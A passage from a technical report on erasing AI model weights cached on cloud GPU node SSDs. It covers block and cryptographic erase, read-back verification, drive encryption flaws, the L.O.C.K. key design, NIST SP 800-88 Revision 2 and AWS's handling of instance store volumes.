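| Sanitize overwrite, 16 passes | 3.6 hours | 4.1 TB at 5 GB/s |

Tanguy's figures are old and come from a manufacturer, but the time for a block erase is plausible for a modern drive. With 4.1 TB of flash in 9.4 MB blocks, each example drive has about 434,000 blocks. At 3.5 milliseconds each, erasing them one at a time would take 25 minutes. A drive's many flash chips can work in parallel, and erasing 64 blocks at a time would cut this to about 24 seconds. Scaling Tanguy's figure in proportion to capacity would instead give about four minutes for a 3.84 TB drive.

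The Sanitize Status log has fields for the drive's own estimate of how long each type of sanitize operation takes, in seconds, although manufacturers may leave them unspecified. The overwrite estimate assumes 16 passes.

Setting the number of overwrite passes to 0 also results in 16 passes, according to Arch Linux. On flash that lasts for about 1,000 cycles, 16 passes would use up 1.6% of the drive's life. An operator who made this mistake at every change of tenant would wear out the drive through cleaning alone after about 60 changes. Hatfield considers overwriting unsuitable for flash because of this wear.

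The time savings make it easier to clean a node after every tenant. Leaving GPUs idle for thirteen minutes wastes a lot of GPU time when tenants change often. A block erase takes a few minutes, about as long as the example model takes to load.

### What can reading the drive back prove?

Reading the drive after an erase is a good way to detect a failure, because if the old weights are still readable, the erase didn't work, even if the log reports success. This test would have caught the drive in Wei and colleagues' study that reported a successful erase but left its file system intact.

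A complete read is practical, since reading 3.84 TB at 7 GB per second takes about nine minutes. Hatfield recommends checking everything but accepts that representative sampling may be adequate. Sampling works well for large failures. If 1% of the addresses still return old data, 500 reads at random addresses have a 99% chance of finding some. But if only 9.4 MB remains, a 95% chance of finding any of it requires about 1.2 million reads, so a full read is better.

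Reading back zeros is much weaker evidence that the flash was erased. The drive normally deallocates its addresses at the end of a Sanitize operation, and then returns a fixed value for them without reading the flash. A drive that had emptied its address table but erased nothing would give the same result. Zeros from every address show that the next tenant would also get zeros from ordinary reads, so they are useful evidence for a Clear, but they can't establish a Purge.

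To check the flash itself, the operator can instruct the drive not to deallocate the addresses after sanitizing. Reads then go to the flash, but many fail. Drives store error-correction data alongside user data, and a block erase or crypto erase leaves the two inconsistent, so the drive returns an error instead of the contents.

Some drives solve this by writing new data to all the flash after the erase, which makes every address readable. NVM Express points out that the extra write adds wear and keeps an auditor from telling whether the original erase worked, because the auditor sees only the later data.

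A newer feature lets the drive enter a "media verification" state after a successful sanitize. NVM Express says that in this state the drive returns what it reads from the flash despite data-integrity errors. Repeated reads of the same address may give different results. Suhler says this is meant to let manufacturers hide how reliable their flash is. When the drive leaves the state, it deallocates everything.

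The data an auditor should expect to read back depends on the operation. After an overwrite, the drive should return the chosen pattern. After a block erase, the value depends on the manufacturer. After a crypto erase, the standard specifies no value, and the drive will typically return what looks like noise. An auditor who knows what was on the drive can confirm that the old data no longer appears, but can't tell from the noise whether a copy of the old key still exists.

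Even media verification covers only the flash behind the drive's addresses. The auditor can't see the rest, which includes retired blocks. In the example, this leaves 0.26 TB of each drive unchecked. NVM Express acknowledges that the result of a Sanitize operation is "very difficult to prove as complete". Removing the chips and reading them in a laboratory bypasses the drive's interface, but the auditor then loses information about how the drive encoded its data, which chips hold firmware, and which blocks it had retired.

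There appears to be no well-documented case of an NVMe drive that reported a successful Sanitize but left its data readable. This is weak reassurance, because independent tests of these commands are also scarce. In 2024 the IEEE working group that Suhler chairs was still exploring whether to set up a certification program. Large providers can run their own tests by filling a sample drive of each model and firmware version with a known pattern, sanitizing it, and searching for the pattern. It is important to repeat the test after firmware updates, which could change how the drive carries out the command.

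## When does destroying the key destroy the weights?

Destroying an encryption key makes cached weights unreadable if the drive only ever held them in encrypted form and nobody can get a usable copy of the key. This method, cryptographic erase, takes a second or two however large the model is. But the encrypted weights stay in the flash, so a forgotten copy of the key can make them readable again.

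### How a drive encrypts weights

Drives that encrypt their data generally use AES, the US government's standard cipher, in a mode called XTS. AES uses a secret key to turn each 16-byte block of data into 16 bytes of ciphertext. With AES alone, identical blocks would have identical ciphertext, which would reveal patterns in the data. XTS avoids this by mixing in the block's address. For a block of data P, the ciphertext C is

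C = AES(K1, P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

Here K1 and K2 are two different keys, T is a value computed from the block's address with K2, and ⊕ compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Anyone with both keys can compute T and reverse the steps.

The media encryption key consists of two 256-bit parts, K1 and K2, which total 64 bytes. On each drive of the example node, those 64 bytes give access to 167 GB of weights.

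The drive needs the media encryption key again after a power cut, so it usually keeps a copy in flash. It protects that copy by "wrapping" it, which means encrypting it under another key. The wrapping key might come from a password, a secret in the drive's hardware or a key management service, and may itself be wrapped by a further key. Wrapping lets a user change a password without re-encrypting the whole drive, because the drive only has to rewrap the 64-byte key. It also lets the operator choose which key to destroy. Chandramouli and Hibbard define cryptographic erase as sanitizing either the media encryption key or the key that protects it.

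### Every copy of the key has to become useless

For a cryptographic erase to work, one of these must be true of each copy of the media encryption key:

- The copy is gone.
- The copy is wrapped, and every key that could unwrap it is gone.

The same test applies to the wrapping keys. A wrapping key isn't gone if a key management service has a backup of it, or if it was derived from a password that somebody remembers or could guess.

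Suppose that the media encryption key for one drive exists in three places, and that the operator destroys wrapping key A.

| Copy of the media encryption key | Protection | After the operator destroys key A |
|---|---|---|
| In the drive's flash | Wrapped under key A | Useless |
| In the drive's encryption circuit | None | Usable until the drive clears it or loses power |
| In the operator's backup | Wrapped under key B | Usable by anyone who has key B |

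The weights remain recoverable until the operator clears the encryption circuit and destroys either the backup or every copy of key B.

### How much effort would recovery take?

In their July 2025 draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard say that the effort needed to decrypt the data without the key is the lesser of the strength of the key and the strength of the algorithm and mode. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, where *n* bits means roughly 2ⁿ steps of work.

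If a 128-bit key is random and the algorithm has no useful weakness, an attacker would have to try up to 2¹²⁸ keys. At a billion billion guesses per second, trying them all would take about ten trillion years. A 256-bit key squares the number of possible keys.

A drive labeled "AES-256" can still have a weak key if it generated the key badly. If a faulty random number generator could produce only 2⁴⁰ different keys, an attacker who knew about the fault could try them all in about 18 minutes at a billion guesses per second. The attacker would recognize the right key because weight files have predictable headers.

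A weak wrapping key causes the same problem. There are about 209 billion passwords of eight lowercase letters, and at the same speed an attacker could try them all in three and a half minutes, unless the drive is designed to slow each guess. Chandramouli and Hibbard therefore advise buyers to ask manufacturers which cipher a drive uses and how it generates and wraps its keys. US federal agencies must use encryption modules validated under FIPS 140, a government standard that covers such details.

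### Where to encrypt

A self-encrypting drive's controller encrypts everything written to the drive, and the user can't turn this off. The drive generates and stores the media encryption key. But the controller also decrypts the data for anyone who sends an ordinary read command, so the encryption doesn't stop the next tenant from reading the weights until the drive destroys the old key. A technician who moves an unerased drive to another server can read them too, unless somebody has set a password that locks the drive.

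Alternatively, the provider can encrypt the data before it reaches the drive, using a card or another hardware module in the server. AWS does this, and Google Cloud also encrypts local drives automatically. If the module keeps the key only in its own memory, a failed drive that leaves the building contains ciphertext but not the key. The tenant has to trust the provider to run the module properly and to discard the key when the instance ends.

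A tenant can also encrypt the cache in the operating system, so that the drive and the provider's storage hardware receive only ciphertext. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that encryption software typically stores its keys in the file system or elsewhere on the same drive. For such software, they recommend combining cryptographic erase with another method unless the organization is confident that it can destroy every copy of the key. Destroying every copy is easier with a weight cache than with most data, because the tenant can generate a random key at startup, hold it only in main memory, and download the weights again if a reboot loses the key.

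The table shows how each choice fares against the three kinds of reader.

| Place of encryption | Who holds the key | Next tenant | Administrator or intruder during use | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the drive | The drive, sometimes with a password held by the host | Stopped after the drive destroys the key | Not stopped | Stopped after a proper erase; before that, only by a sound password lock |
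| Provider's card or module | The provider's hardware | Stopped after the module discards the key | Depends on the provider's design | Stopped if no key leaves with the drive |
| Tenant's operating system | The tenant | Stopped if no usable key is on the drive | Usually not stopped, because the key is in main memory | Stopped if no usable key is on the drive |

Some drives combine these arrangements in a scheme called Key Per I/O, where the drive encrypts the data but the host supplies the keys. According to slides from the storage industry association SNIA (2023), the host sends the drive wrapped media encryption keys, each with a tag. Every read or write then includes a tag that selects the key. The drive never stores these keys in permanent memory, so it loses them when the power goes off. To erase one customer's data, the operator deletes that customer's key from both the drive's cache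 and the key manager outside the drive. If the key manager keeps its copy, the data can still be recovered.

### How a cryptographic erase can fail

Destroying the key has no effect on weights written to the drive before encryption began. If a tenant caches a model and turns on software encryption afterward, readable pages may remain in the flash. Chandramouli and Hibbard say not to use cryptographic erase as a Purge in this situation, or when nobody knows whether sensitive data reached the drive before encryption. Self-encrypting drives largely avoid the problem because they encrypt from the start, though they may leave small areas such as device logs unencrypted.

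Backup keys are another common weakness. Companies often keep spare keys, or deposit them with another party ("escrow"), so that they can still recover their data if they lose a password. If there is a spare copy of the media encryption key, the weights can still be decrypted after the drive erases its own copy. A spare wrapping key is dangerous only if an old wrapped copy of the media encryption key is still in the flash. Weight caches don't need backup keys, since the owner has the model elsewhere.

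Old copies of the key can stay in flash for the same reason that old weights do, for example after a password change makes the drive wrap the key again. A drive often leaves the factory with its media encryption key accessible without a password. When the buyer sets a password, the drive wraps the key, but it also has to erase the unprotected copy. Chandramouli and Hibbard tell buyers to ask how the drive does this, and they suggest a block erase for a key in an SSD.

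The faint charge left after a block erase poses a limited risk to keys. Buddhanoy recovered at most about 80% of the bits from erased flash. If the errors are independent and the attacker doesn't know which bits are wrong, a 256-bit key with 80% of its bits correct still leaves about 2¹⁸⁵ likely candidates. An attacker with several old copies of the same key could compare them to correct errors.

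Firmware can also report success too readily. Chandramouli and Hibbard include a sample of the statement they want manufacturers to publish. It describes a hypothetical drive that finds a defect where a key is stored, tries to rewrite that location, and reports success if the rest of the operation works. The sample doesn't cover what happens if the rewrite fails. A real drive that behaved this way could leave the key on a worn-out flash page while the log showed a successful erase. On drives with several media encryption keys, one command may also leave some of them unchanged.

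### What researchers found in 2019

Carlo Meijer and Bernard van Gastel examined such faults in *Self-Encrypting Deception* (2019). They reverse-engineered the firmware of several SSDs made by three manufacturers between 2014 and 2018. On many of these drives, they could recover all the data without knowing the password or any other secret.

On some drives, the firmware checked the password against a stored value but did not use the password to protect the key. The drive already had everything it needed to decrypt the data, so an attacker who could modify the firmware to skip this check could unlock the drive without the password.

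When a user set a password on the Samsung 840 EVO, the drive stored a protected version of the key, but wear leveling could leave the unprotected version elsewhere in the flash.

A bad password check exposes a drive removed without being erased, such as a failed one. It doesn't matter after a cryptographic erase that really destroys the media encryption key, because no key is left to unlock. A leftover key is worse for a reused node because it could make the weights readable even after an erase that seemed to succeed.

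The study led Microsoft to change BitLocker, the disk encryption program in Windows. BitLocker had relied on a drive's own encryption whenever the drive offered it, but in 2019 Microsoft made software encryption the default for newly encrypted drives. Meijer and van Gastel mostly studied consumer models, and their results can't show how many of today's data-center drives have similar faults.

Large cloud companies still had doubts about drive encryption years later. Slides from the 2024 Future of Memory and Storage conference described implementations as varying in quality, auditing as "a chore", and fixes after deployment as "herculean". The slides introduced a shared design meant to take key management out of each manufacturer's firmware.

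### L.O.C.K.

That design is L.O.C.K., short for Layered Open-source Cryptographic Key management. It began at the Open Compute Project, through which companies share data-center hardware designs. CHIPS Alliance (2025), an open-source chip group, published version 1.0 of the specification in September 2025. Contributors include Microsoft, Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm, and the document describes L.O.C.K. as a commitment for storage products for Google and Microsoft.

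L.O.C.K. adds a separate key management block to the drive's controller. Only this block can read media encryption keys and load them into the encryption circuit. The drive's main firmware can send the block commands to load or remove a key but cannot read the key, so a firmware bug like those found in 2019 should not reveal it.

The block protects every media encryption key with a secret that it computes from several others:

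- A hard epoch key, which comes partly from a random number stored in fuses on the chip.
- A soft epoch key, which the drive's firmware keeps in rewritable memory such as flash.
- A data protection key, which belongs to the owner of the data and may depend on a password.
- Optional keys from other parties, who must all agree before the drive can decrypt the data.

If any one of these is missing, the drive can't recover the media encryption key. Destroying either epoch key therefore cryptographically erases the whole drive. Old wrapped keys may remain in the flash, but nobody can unwrap them.

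The fuses address the risk of keys surviving in flash. A chip can change each fuse only once, and the drive destroys the stored number by blowing every fuse that holds it. CHIPS Alliance considers recovery afterward "highly difficult", even for the nation-state attackers in its threat model.

Because fuses don't reset, each drive has a limited number of these hard erases. The specification requires between 4 and 16 fuse slots, and every hard erase uses one up. A drive with four slots would run out after four months if it were hard-erased at every monthly change of tenant. It would make more sense for a provider to destroy the soft key between tenants and save the hard erase for a drive that is about to leave the building. After using the last slot, the provider can switch the drive permanently to a fixed value. The drive then keeps working and reports that its hard key is available but unerasable,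 so later erasures depend on the soft key.

L.O.C.K. also limits the damage from copies of a key kept outside the drive. When the host supplies a key under Key Per I/O, the block mixes it with the drive's own secrets before using it. Once the drive has destroyed those secrets, a forgotten copy in the key manager can't decrypt anything. However, a requirement in Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, currently doesn't allow drives to alter supplied keys in this way. A drive that has to meet that requirement can't offer Key Per I/O through L.O.C.K.

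The drive's main firmware still has to start the erase, destroy the epoch keys in the right order and clear the encryption circuit after a soft erase. A bug could prevent any of these steps. The key management block reports whether the epoch keys still exist, which is better evidence for an operator than the random-looking data a drive may return after a cryptographic erase. CHIPS Alliance also expects each product to undergo a security review that checks whether the manufacturer has integrated the design correctly.

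### Could somebody decrypt the weights years later?

Relying on cryptographic erase alone carries a risk, because it leaves ciphertext that somebody could copy and keep until a better attack appears. How serious the risk is depends on how AES might fail and how long the weights will be worth stealing.

Faster computers don't help much in searching for a destroyed 256-bit key. Even a large quantum computer using Grover's algorithm, the best known general method for speeding up such a search, would need about 2¹²⁸ steps.

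A mathematical weakness in AES would be more serious, and AI has started to help in the search for one. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack found by Claude Mythos Preview. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best previous attacks of its kind, but it works only on a version of AES-128 reduced to seven rounds of scrambling. Full AES-128 has ten rounds, and AES-256 has fourteen.

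The attack also needs data that someone who finds an old drive couldn't get. The attacker must get about 2¹⁰⁵ blocks of their choice encrypted under the secret key. In the example, one drive's share of the weights is only about 2³³ blocks, and nobody can encrypt more once the key is destroyed. The attack therefore gives no way to read a discarded drive.

Destroying the key protects the weights only if AES remains unbroken for as long as they are valuable, and nobody can prove that it will. Adding a block erase removes nearly all the ciphertext, but a drive too broken to accept commands can't run one. If such a drive leaves the building without being physically destroyed, only the encryption protects its contents.

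### Keys that travel under public-key encryption

AES uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so the sender and receiver must both have it. Systems often use public-key encryption to deliver that key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the receiver's public key, but decrypting it takes a private key that the receiver never shares. The delivered AES key is then only as safe as the public-key method, which relies on different mathematics.

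Key Per I/O gives an example. According to SNIA, the host may send the drive its wrapping key encrypted with RSA, a widely used public-key method. If RSA failed, an attacker could proceed as follows:

1. Record the RSA-encrypted wrapping key and the wrapped media encryption keys on their way to the drive.
2. Obtain the drive, or a copy of its ciphertext.
3. Break RSA to recover the wrapping key, and use it to unwrap the media encryption keys.
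4. Decrypt the weights.

The drive would have lost its own keys at power-off, but the attacker's recordings would still contain them. AES could be perfectly sound throughout.

This distinction matters for the December 5, 2026 announcement by Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) that each had discovered mathematical flaws in some cryptography now used online. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and withheld their methods.

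The statement names no algorithms, so it is not evidence that AES is affected. Both companies urge a faster move to NIST's post-quantum standards, which suggests the weakness is not in AES, because those standards replace public-key methods and would not fix a flaw in AES. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the weakness is in elliptic-curve cryptography, a family of public-key methods.

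L.O.C.K. can protect the access keys that other parties send to a drive with P-384, an elliptic-curve method, with ML-KEM, a post-quantum standard, or with both. An attacker who had recorded an access key protected only by P-384 could recover it by breaking P-384. But the attacker would still need the drive's epoch keys, which are never sent this way, so even a complete break of P-384 would not reverse an erase that had destroyed those keys.

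Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that Anthropic published a new method for attacking ML-KEM with a quantum computer. The attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe, and Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses they announced in December are unrelated to it.

An attacker who can break public-key encryption might not need the drive. The weights usually reach the node over a network connection that uses public-key methods to agree on an AES key. If the attacker had recorded that download, they could decrypt it and get the whole model, even if the provider later erased the cache completely.

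## What does NIST SP 800-88 ask for?

NIST SP 800-88 asks an organization to choose how to clean a drive based on how sensitive the data is, whether the drive will be reused, and whether it will leave the organization's control. For valuable weights, this generally means a Purge before a provider gives the node to another tenant, and a Purge or Destroy before a drive leaves the building. The guidelines are awkward to apply to rented servers because the company that controls the drives doesn't own the weights.

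### What changed in 2025

NIST first published the guidelines in 2006. The current version, Revision 2 by Chandramouli and Hibbard, replaced the December 2014 revision on September 26, 2025. The 2014 revision had appendices with instructions for each type of device, which Revision 2 drops because such instructions go out of date. Revision 2 instead refers readers to IEEE 2883, specifications from the US National Security Agency (NSA), or another standard that their organization has approved. Cryptographic erase is the only technique it still covers in detail.

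A provider that claims to follow SP 800-88 could therefore be using any of several standards, so a tenant can't tell from the claim alone which commands the provider runs on its drives.

Most of Revision 2 is about running a sanitization program. The organization writes a policy that sets a minimum sanitization method for each level of data sensitivity, assigns responsibilities, and specifies which records to keep and which assurances to require from drive manufacturers. In the July 2025 public draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard advise planning for sanitization before buying equipment, because a drive without an effective erase command may have to be destroyed. The buyer of a GPU node should therefore check which Sanitize operations its drives support before anyone caches weights on them.

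Revision 2 also covers virtual storage, such as cloud storage, where customers never deal with the physical drives.

NIST changed some passages between the draft and the final version. The draft called degaussing a potential way to destroy a device. *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, Connolly's article for the data-erasure company Blancco, reports that the final version states that degaussing "does not currently constitute a destroy sanitization technique". The draft is still a good guide to NIST's reasoning, but a contract should quote the final text.

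### Who has to follow it?

NIST wrote the guidelines for US federal agencies. FIPS 200, a separate federal standard, requires agencies to have a sanitization program, and NIST's catalog of security controls requires them to sanitize digital media before disposal or reuse outside the organization. The guidelines don't apply to national security systems unless the officials in charge of those systems approve.

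Private companies can follow SP 800-88 voluntarily, or a contract can require them to. The guidelines leave so much to the organization's judgment that a contract requiring only "compliance with SP 800-88" is weak. The owner of the weights would do better to specify the method and technique, such as a Purge by block erase, and when the provider must carry it out.

The draft calls for sanitizing drives that hold secret weights, but one sentence could mislead a private company into thinking otherwise. Read literally, it exempts such drives, because it covers any unclassified media that have never been in a classified system and hold no personal data or restricted government information. However, Chandramouli and Hibbard also include proprietary information in their definition of confidentiality, and they allow disposal without sanitization only if disclosure would harm nobody and cause no financial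 loss, a condition that secret weights clearly don't meet.

NIST SP 800-88 gives a mass-produced program on a DVD in an unopened package as an example of media that can be discarded without sanitization. Weights that anyone can download would probably qualify too. But a used drive may still need sanitization because it may also hold customers' prompts, logs or a privately modified version of the model.

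### Clear, Purge and Destroy in detail

Clear replaces or removes the data in every location a user can address. The usual technique is to overwrite the drive with ordinary write commands. If a device doesn't allow that, a factory reset counts as a Clear, provided the user can't retrieve the old data through the device's interface.

Some older procedures called for overwriting hard drives many times, in some cases 39. NIST SP 800-88 advises against this because the extra passes add very little protection. It recommends Purge or Destroy when Clear is not enough. It also warns that people who learned to overwrite magnetic disks may expose data by doing the same with flash drives.

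Purge has to defeat "state-of-the-art laboratory techniques". The draft defines these as the most advanced methods currently available and assumes that a nation-state could use them. A technique that counts as a Purge today could therefore stop counting if laboratories get better at reading erased flash.

This definition is hard to apply to Buddhanoy's partial recovery of data from erased chips, because the draft gives no percentage at which recovery becomes "feasible". A block erase still seems adequate for weights, since Buddhanoy's method would recover only a very poor copy of a model.

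Specialists haven't settled the question either. *The Storage Security Shake-Up* (Chandramouli, Suhler and Hibbard, 2026) lists open questions for a webinar, including how Clear and Purge differ and whether resistance to laboratory techniques should remain the threshold for Purge.

Destroy must also prevent laboratory recovery, so breaking a drive isn't always enough. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that bending a device, cutting it or shooting a hole through it may leave parts that a laboratory can read. An SSD spreads data over several chips, so a hole through one leaves the others intact.

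The draft lists five techniques: disintegrating, incinerating, melting, pulverizing and shredding. It recommends pulverizing and shredding only for the least sensitive data. IEEE 2883 no longer approves either. SNIA explains that a 2 mm square of a hard disk's platter can hold large amounts of recoverable data. That reason applies less clearly to flash, since reading a fragment of a chip might require the kind of microscopy that Kim and colleagues considered very difficult. Even so, a company that promises to follow IEEE 2883 can't simply shred its SSDs.

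### The decision flow

Under NIST SP 800-88, an organization first rates the data as low, moderate or high sensitivity, according to the harm that disclosure would cause. It then determines whether anyone will reuse the drive. If not, destroying it may be the simplest and cheapest choice. If the drive will be reused, the way to sanitize it depends on whether it stays under the organization's control.

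The table combines Connolly's account of the final version with the draft's advice on when to accept a Clear.

| Sensitivity of the data | Drive reused inside the organization | Drive leaves the organization's control |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Purge if possible, otherwise Clear | Purge may be enough |
| Moderate | Purge if possible; the owner may accept the risk of Clear | Purge may be enough |
| High | Purge | Destroy |

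The final version of SP 800-88 states that "when possible, the purge sanitization method should be used instead of the clear", so Clear is mainly a fallback. The draft notes that most devices support some form of Clear but not all have a reliable Purge. Data-center NVMe drives that support Sanitize have a reliable Purge, so a provider needs a good reason to only overwrite them.

The sanitization flow guides a risk decision and leaves some room for judgment. NIST SP 800-88 tells organizations to weigh the cost of sanitization, the likely cost of recovering the data, and how long the data will remain sensitive.

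NIST SP 800-88 treats a drive as under the organization's control if a technician repairs it on site under supervision, or if it is sent out for maintenance under a contract that protects the confidentiality of its contents. A drive exchanged under warranty that won't come back is outside the organization's control, and so is equipment returned at the end of a lease.

### Three cases on the example node

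Suppose that the 1 TB model on the example node is unreleased and its owner rates the weights as highly sensitive.

In the first case, the owner of the weights also owns the node and keeps it for another job. If the new job runs the same model for the same team, the drives don't need to be sanitized, and erasing the cache would only slow the next start. If the node moves to a team that isn't allowed to have the weights, the drives need a Purge even though they stay inside the company. Chandramouli and Hibbard give a similar example, in which a sales department has no need to see the engineers' source code.

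In the second case, a cloud provider passes the node to another tenant. The provider still owns the drives and keeps them in its building, so it can treat this as reuse inside its own organization. The flow then leads to Purge, or possibly to Clear if the provider assumes that tenants' data is less sensitive. But from the former tenant's point of view, the drives have left its control, so the flow leads to Destroy for highly sensitive data.

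If applied literally, the tenant's answer would require the provider to destroy six working drives after every rental, which few providers would agree to at an ordinary price. The draft doesn't specify whose view should prevail, although it makes everyone who handles the data responsible for it, including companies that store it only briefly. A sensible compromise is for the provider to purge the drives between tenants and destroy them when they leave its control.

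The provider also has to choose a sanitization method without knowing what each tenant stored. The draft's rule is to assume a drive holds data as sensitive as the system it came from. For GPU nodes that customers rent to run proprietary models, this suggests rating every drive as if it held secret weights.

In the third case, one of the six drives fails and the provider exchanges it under warranty. Both points of view give the same answer here, because the drive has left everyone's control with 167 GB of weights on it, and the flow leads to Destroy for highly sensitive data. If the owner had rated the weights as moderate, a Purge might be enough, but a failed drive may not respond to the commands a Purge needs, and destroying it could then be the only option. The supplier may want the drive back, so whether the provider can destroy it is a question for the warranty contract.

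### Is cryptographic erase the only Purge for cloud customers?

In the July 2025 draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard say that cryptographic erase "may be the only viable option" for purging virtual storage, such as cloud storage, because the owner of the data typically has no direct access to the physical drives. They tell organizations to understand their options before storing anything sensitive in virtual storage. BitRaser, another seller of erasure software, summarizes the final version more firmly, calling cryptographic erase the only viable method for virtual storage.

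How thoroughly a tenant can sanitize a weight cache depends on their access to the drive. A bare-metal tenant may be able to run a block erase with the Sanitize command before giving up the node. A tenant with a virtual machine may see only a virtual disk, or a drive that blocks Sanitize commands. That tenant can overwrite or deallocate addresses, which achieves a Clear at best.

The passage also does not specify who performs the erase. The provider has to do it if its hardware holds the encryption key. A tenant can do it only if it has encrypted the cache in software with its own key.

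A cloud tenant may be unable to follow the draft's advice to combine software-based cryptographic erase with a second method, because the tenant may have no other method that qualifies as a Purge. Protecting the data then depends on keeping the key off the drive.

According to BitRaser, the final version adds a requirement that the cryptography offer at least 128 bits of security. Connolly also reports a new warning that future advances, including quantum computers, could make cryptographic erase insufficient for data that stays sensitive for a long time. A customer who can't also run a block erase would then have no second defense.

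Cryptographically erasing a whole drive may soon require destroying several keys instead of one. Chandramouli and colleagues report that IEEE's 2025 standard for XTS encryption recommends encrypting no more than 1 TiB with the same key and sets an absolute limit of 256 TiB. Each 3.84 TB drive in the example node would need at least four keys to follow the recommendation.

### When several customers share a drive

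When several virtual machines share a drive and one customer leaves, the provider has to sanitize only that customer's part, which NIST calls partial sanitization.

NIST SP 800-88 favors sanitizing the whole device whenever possible, because data may have spilled outside the customer's area, for example when the drive moved it away from a bad block. Partial sanitization also usually relies on ordinary writes, unless the drive encrypts each customer's area with a separate key and can destroy that key alone.

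The draft then discusses a data-center drive that several customers share. When one customer leaves and another arrives, the provider may accept partial sanitization to preserve the other customers' data. The draft gives three further reasons that could support this choice:

- The drive stays in the provider's physical possession.
- Customers can reach it only through interface commands.
- The provider trusts the partial method available on that drive.

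BitRaser's summary of the final version includes the preference for sanitizing the whole device and the role of cryptographic erase. It doesn't mention the shared-drive example, so a provider should check the final text before using that example to justify its practice.

The argument is reasonable for the next tenant, but its first two reasons no longer apply once the drive leaves the data center. By then the drive may hold fragments of data from every customer who has used it since the last full erase, so accepting partial sanitization between tenants makes a final Purge or physical destruction more important.

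None of this should affect a tenant who rents the whole example node.

### Did the erase finish, and was it enough?

Revision 2 separates verification, which checks whether the sanitization technique completed successfully, from validation, which checks whether the technique was good enough for the data. Validation ends in a decision to accept or reject the result.

Suppose a provider overwrites every address on one of the example drives and the software reports no errors. The operation passes verification, but the drive has 0.26 TB of flash that the host can't address, and the provider's policy requires a Purge. The result should therefore fail validation, and the provider has to try a different technique or a more secure method. Chandramouli and Hibbard give almost the same example of a failure, along with a degausser applied to an SSD.

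For verification, the draft of NIST SP 800-88 recommends checking the tool's completion status, any errors, and the health of the drive. It does not consider reading back the contents necessary, in full or by sampling, unless the organization requires it. According to BitRaser, the final version takes the same position. This is more lenient than Hatfield's recommendation to check everything.

This leniency is risky because the SSD that falsely reported a successful erase in the 2011 tests could have passed a check of its status messages. Chandramouli and Hibbard acknowledge that relying on a drive's own commands requires trust in the manufacturer. In its catalog of controls, NIST asks agencies to test their equipment and procedures periodically.

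What counts as "proof" of sanitization was another open question in the 2026 webinar.

### What a certificate records

After sanitization, the organization should complete a certificate for each piece of media, on paper or electronically. The example node needs six certificates. The table shows the main fields from the draft, filled in for one drive.

| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer, model and serial number | Those of the drive in slot 3 |
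| Media type and source | Flash memory, from GPU node 17 |
| Method | Purge |
| Technique | Block erase |
| Tool | Name and version of the erase software |
| Verification method | Completion status and a sample of reads |
| Destination | Same node, next tenant |
| Person responsible | Name, position, contact details and signature, with date and place |

The organization can also record how sensitive the data was before and after sanitization, and where any backups are. Connolly notes that the final version's certificate now mentions validation. Chandramouli and Hibbard let an organization skip the certificates for large numbers of drives with data of very low sensitivity.

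A certificate identifies the drive but doesn't list who used it or what they stored. To connect it to a weight cache, the owner of the weights needs the serial numbers of the drives in the node and the dates of the rental. A virtual machine may not show the real serial numbers, in which case the customer has to ask the provider for them.

Six valid certificates may not account for every copy of the weights. If a technician replaced a failed drive during the rental, seven drives held weights, but the certificates cover only the six now in the node. Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that sanitization records show only what happened to particular devices. To tell whether it missed any, an organization also needs to record when each device arrives at and leaves the place where it was used.

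### Classified data and international standards

Organizations that handle classified data must follow stricter rules. For example, the NSA's guidance on degaussing hard disks requires the operator to deform the platters afterward so that no one can use the disk again. That rule applies to magnetic disks and provides no method for cleaning the flash drives in a GPU node. For other devices, the draft refers to the NSA's manual on sanitizing and destroying storage.

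Many private companies are more likely to encounter ISO/IEC 27040, an international standard for storage security whose second edition came out in January 2024. According to SNIA (2024), it sets requirements for sanitizing both physical media and logical storage, and relies on IEEE 2883 for the media techniques. A company can have its security management certified under a related standard, ISO/IEC 27001, whose supporting guidance refers to ISO/IEC 27040. Chandramouli and colleagues say that auditors now check storage explicitly.

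An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers how a company manages security. It doesn't show that the company purged a particular drive, so the owner of the weights still needs the sanitization record for that drive.

IEEE project P2883.2 will recommend ways to sanitize virtualized and cloud storage, based on the methods in IEEE 2883. Another project, P3406, will set requirements for carrying out Purge and Destruct, and a new version of IEEE 2883 will refer to it. All three documents were still in development in January 2026. P2883.2 will be a recommended practice, so a provider will not have to follow it unless a customer's contract requires it.

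## What do the large clouds do when an instance ends?

AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure automatically encrypt the local NVMe drives in their current machines, and all three say they delete the key when a customer permanently gives up the machine. If that works, the next tenant can't read a leftover weight cache, and a laboratory examining the drive would find only ciphertext. AWS gives the clearest account of when it destroys the keys. Google and Microsoft don't make clear what happens to the keys in some common cases, such as when a customer stops an instance without deleting it. The outside reviews that AWS and Google have published didn't test whether the keys are destroyed.

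In these companies' documents, data that "does not persist" is data the customer can no longer access, but the provider has not necessarily sanitized the drive.

### AWS

AWS calls its local drives "instance store volumes". According to AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2*, a hardware module in the server encrypts everything customers write to the NVMe versions, using XTS-AES-256. The module generates a separate key for each customer and volume. The keys never leave the module, which AWS staff can't access. Customers can't turn the encryption off or supply their own key.

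AWS destroys the keys when the instance stops or terminates. If the example node were an AWS instance with one volume per drive, AWS would have to destroy six 64-byte keys, or 384 bytes in total, to make the 1 TB of weights unreadable.

The table summarizes the main events in AWS's *Data persistence for Amazon EC2 instance store volumes*.

| Event | Local data |
|---|---|
| Reboot | Kept |
| Power failure | Kept, and available after the reboot |
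| Stop, hibernation or termination | Cryptographically erased |
| Shutdown from inside the operating system | Lost |
| Change of instance type | Lost |
| AWS retires the instance | Lost |
| Automatic recovery after a fault | Lost |
| Drive failure | Lost on that drive |

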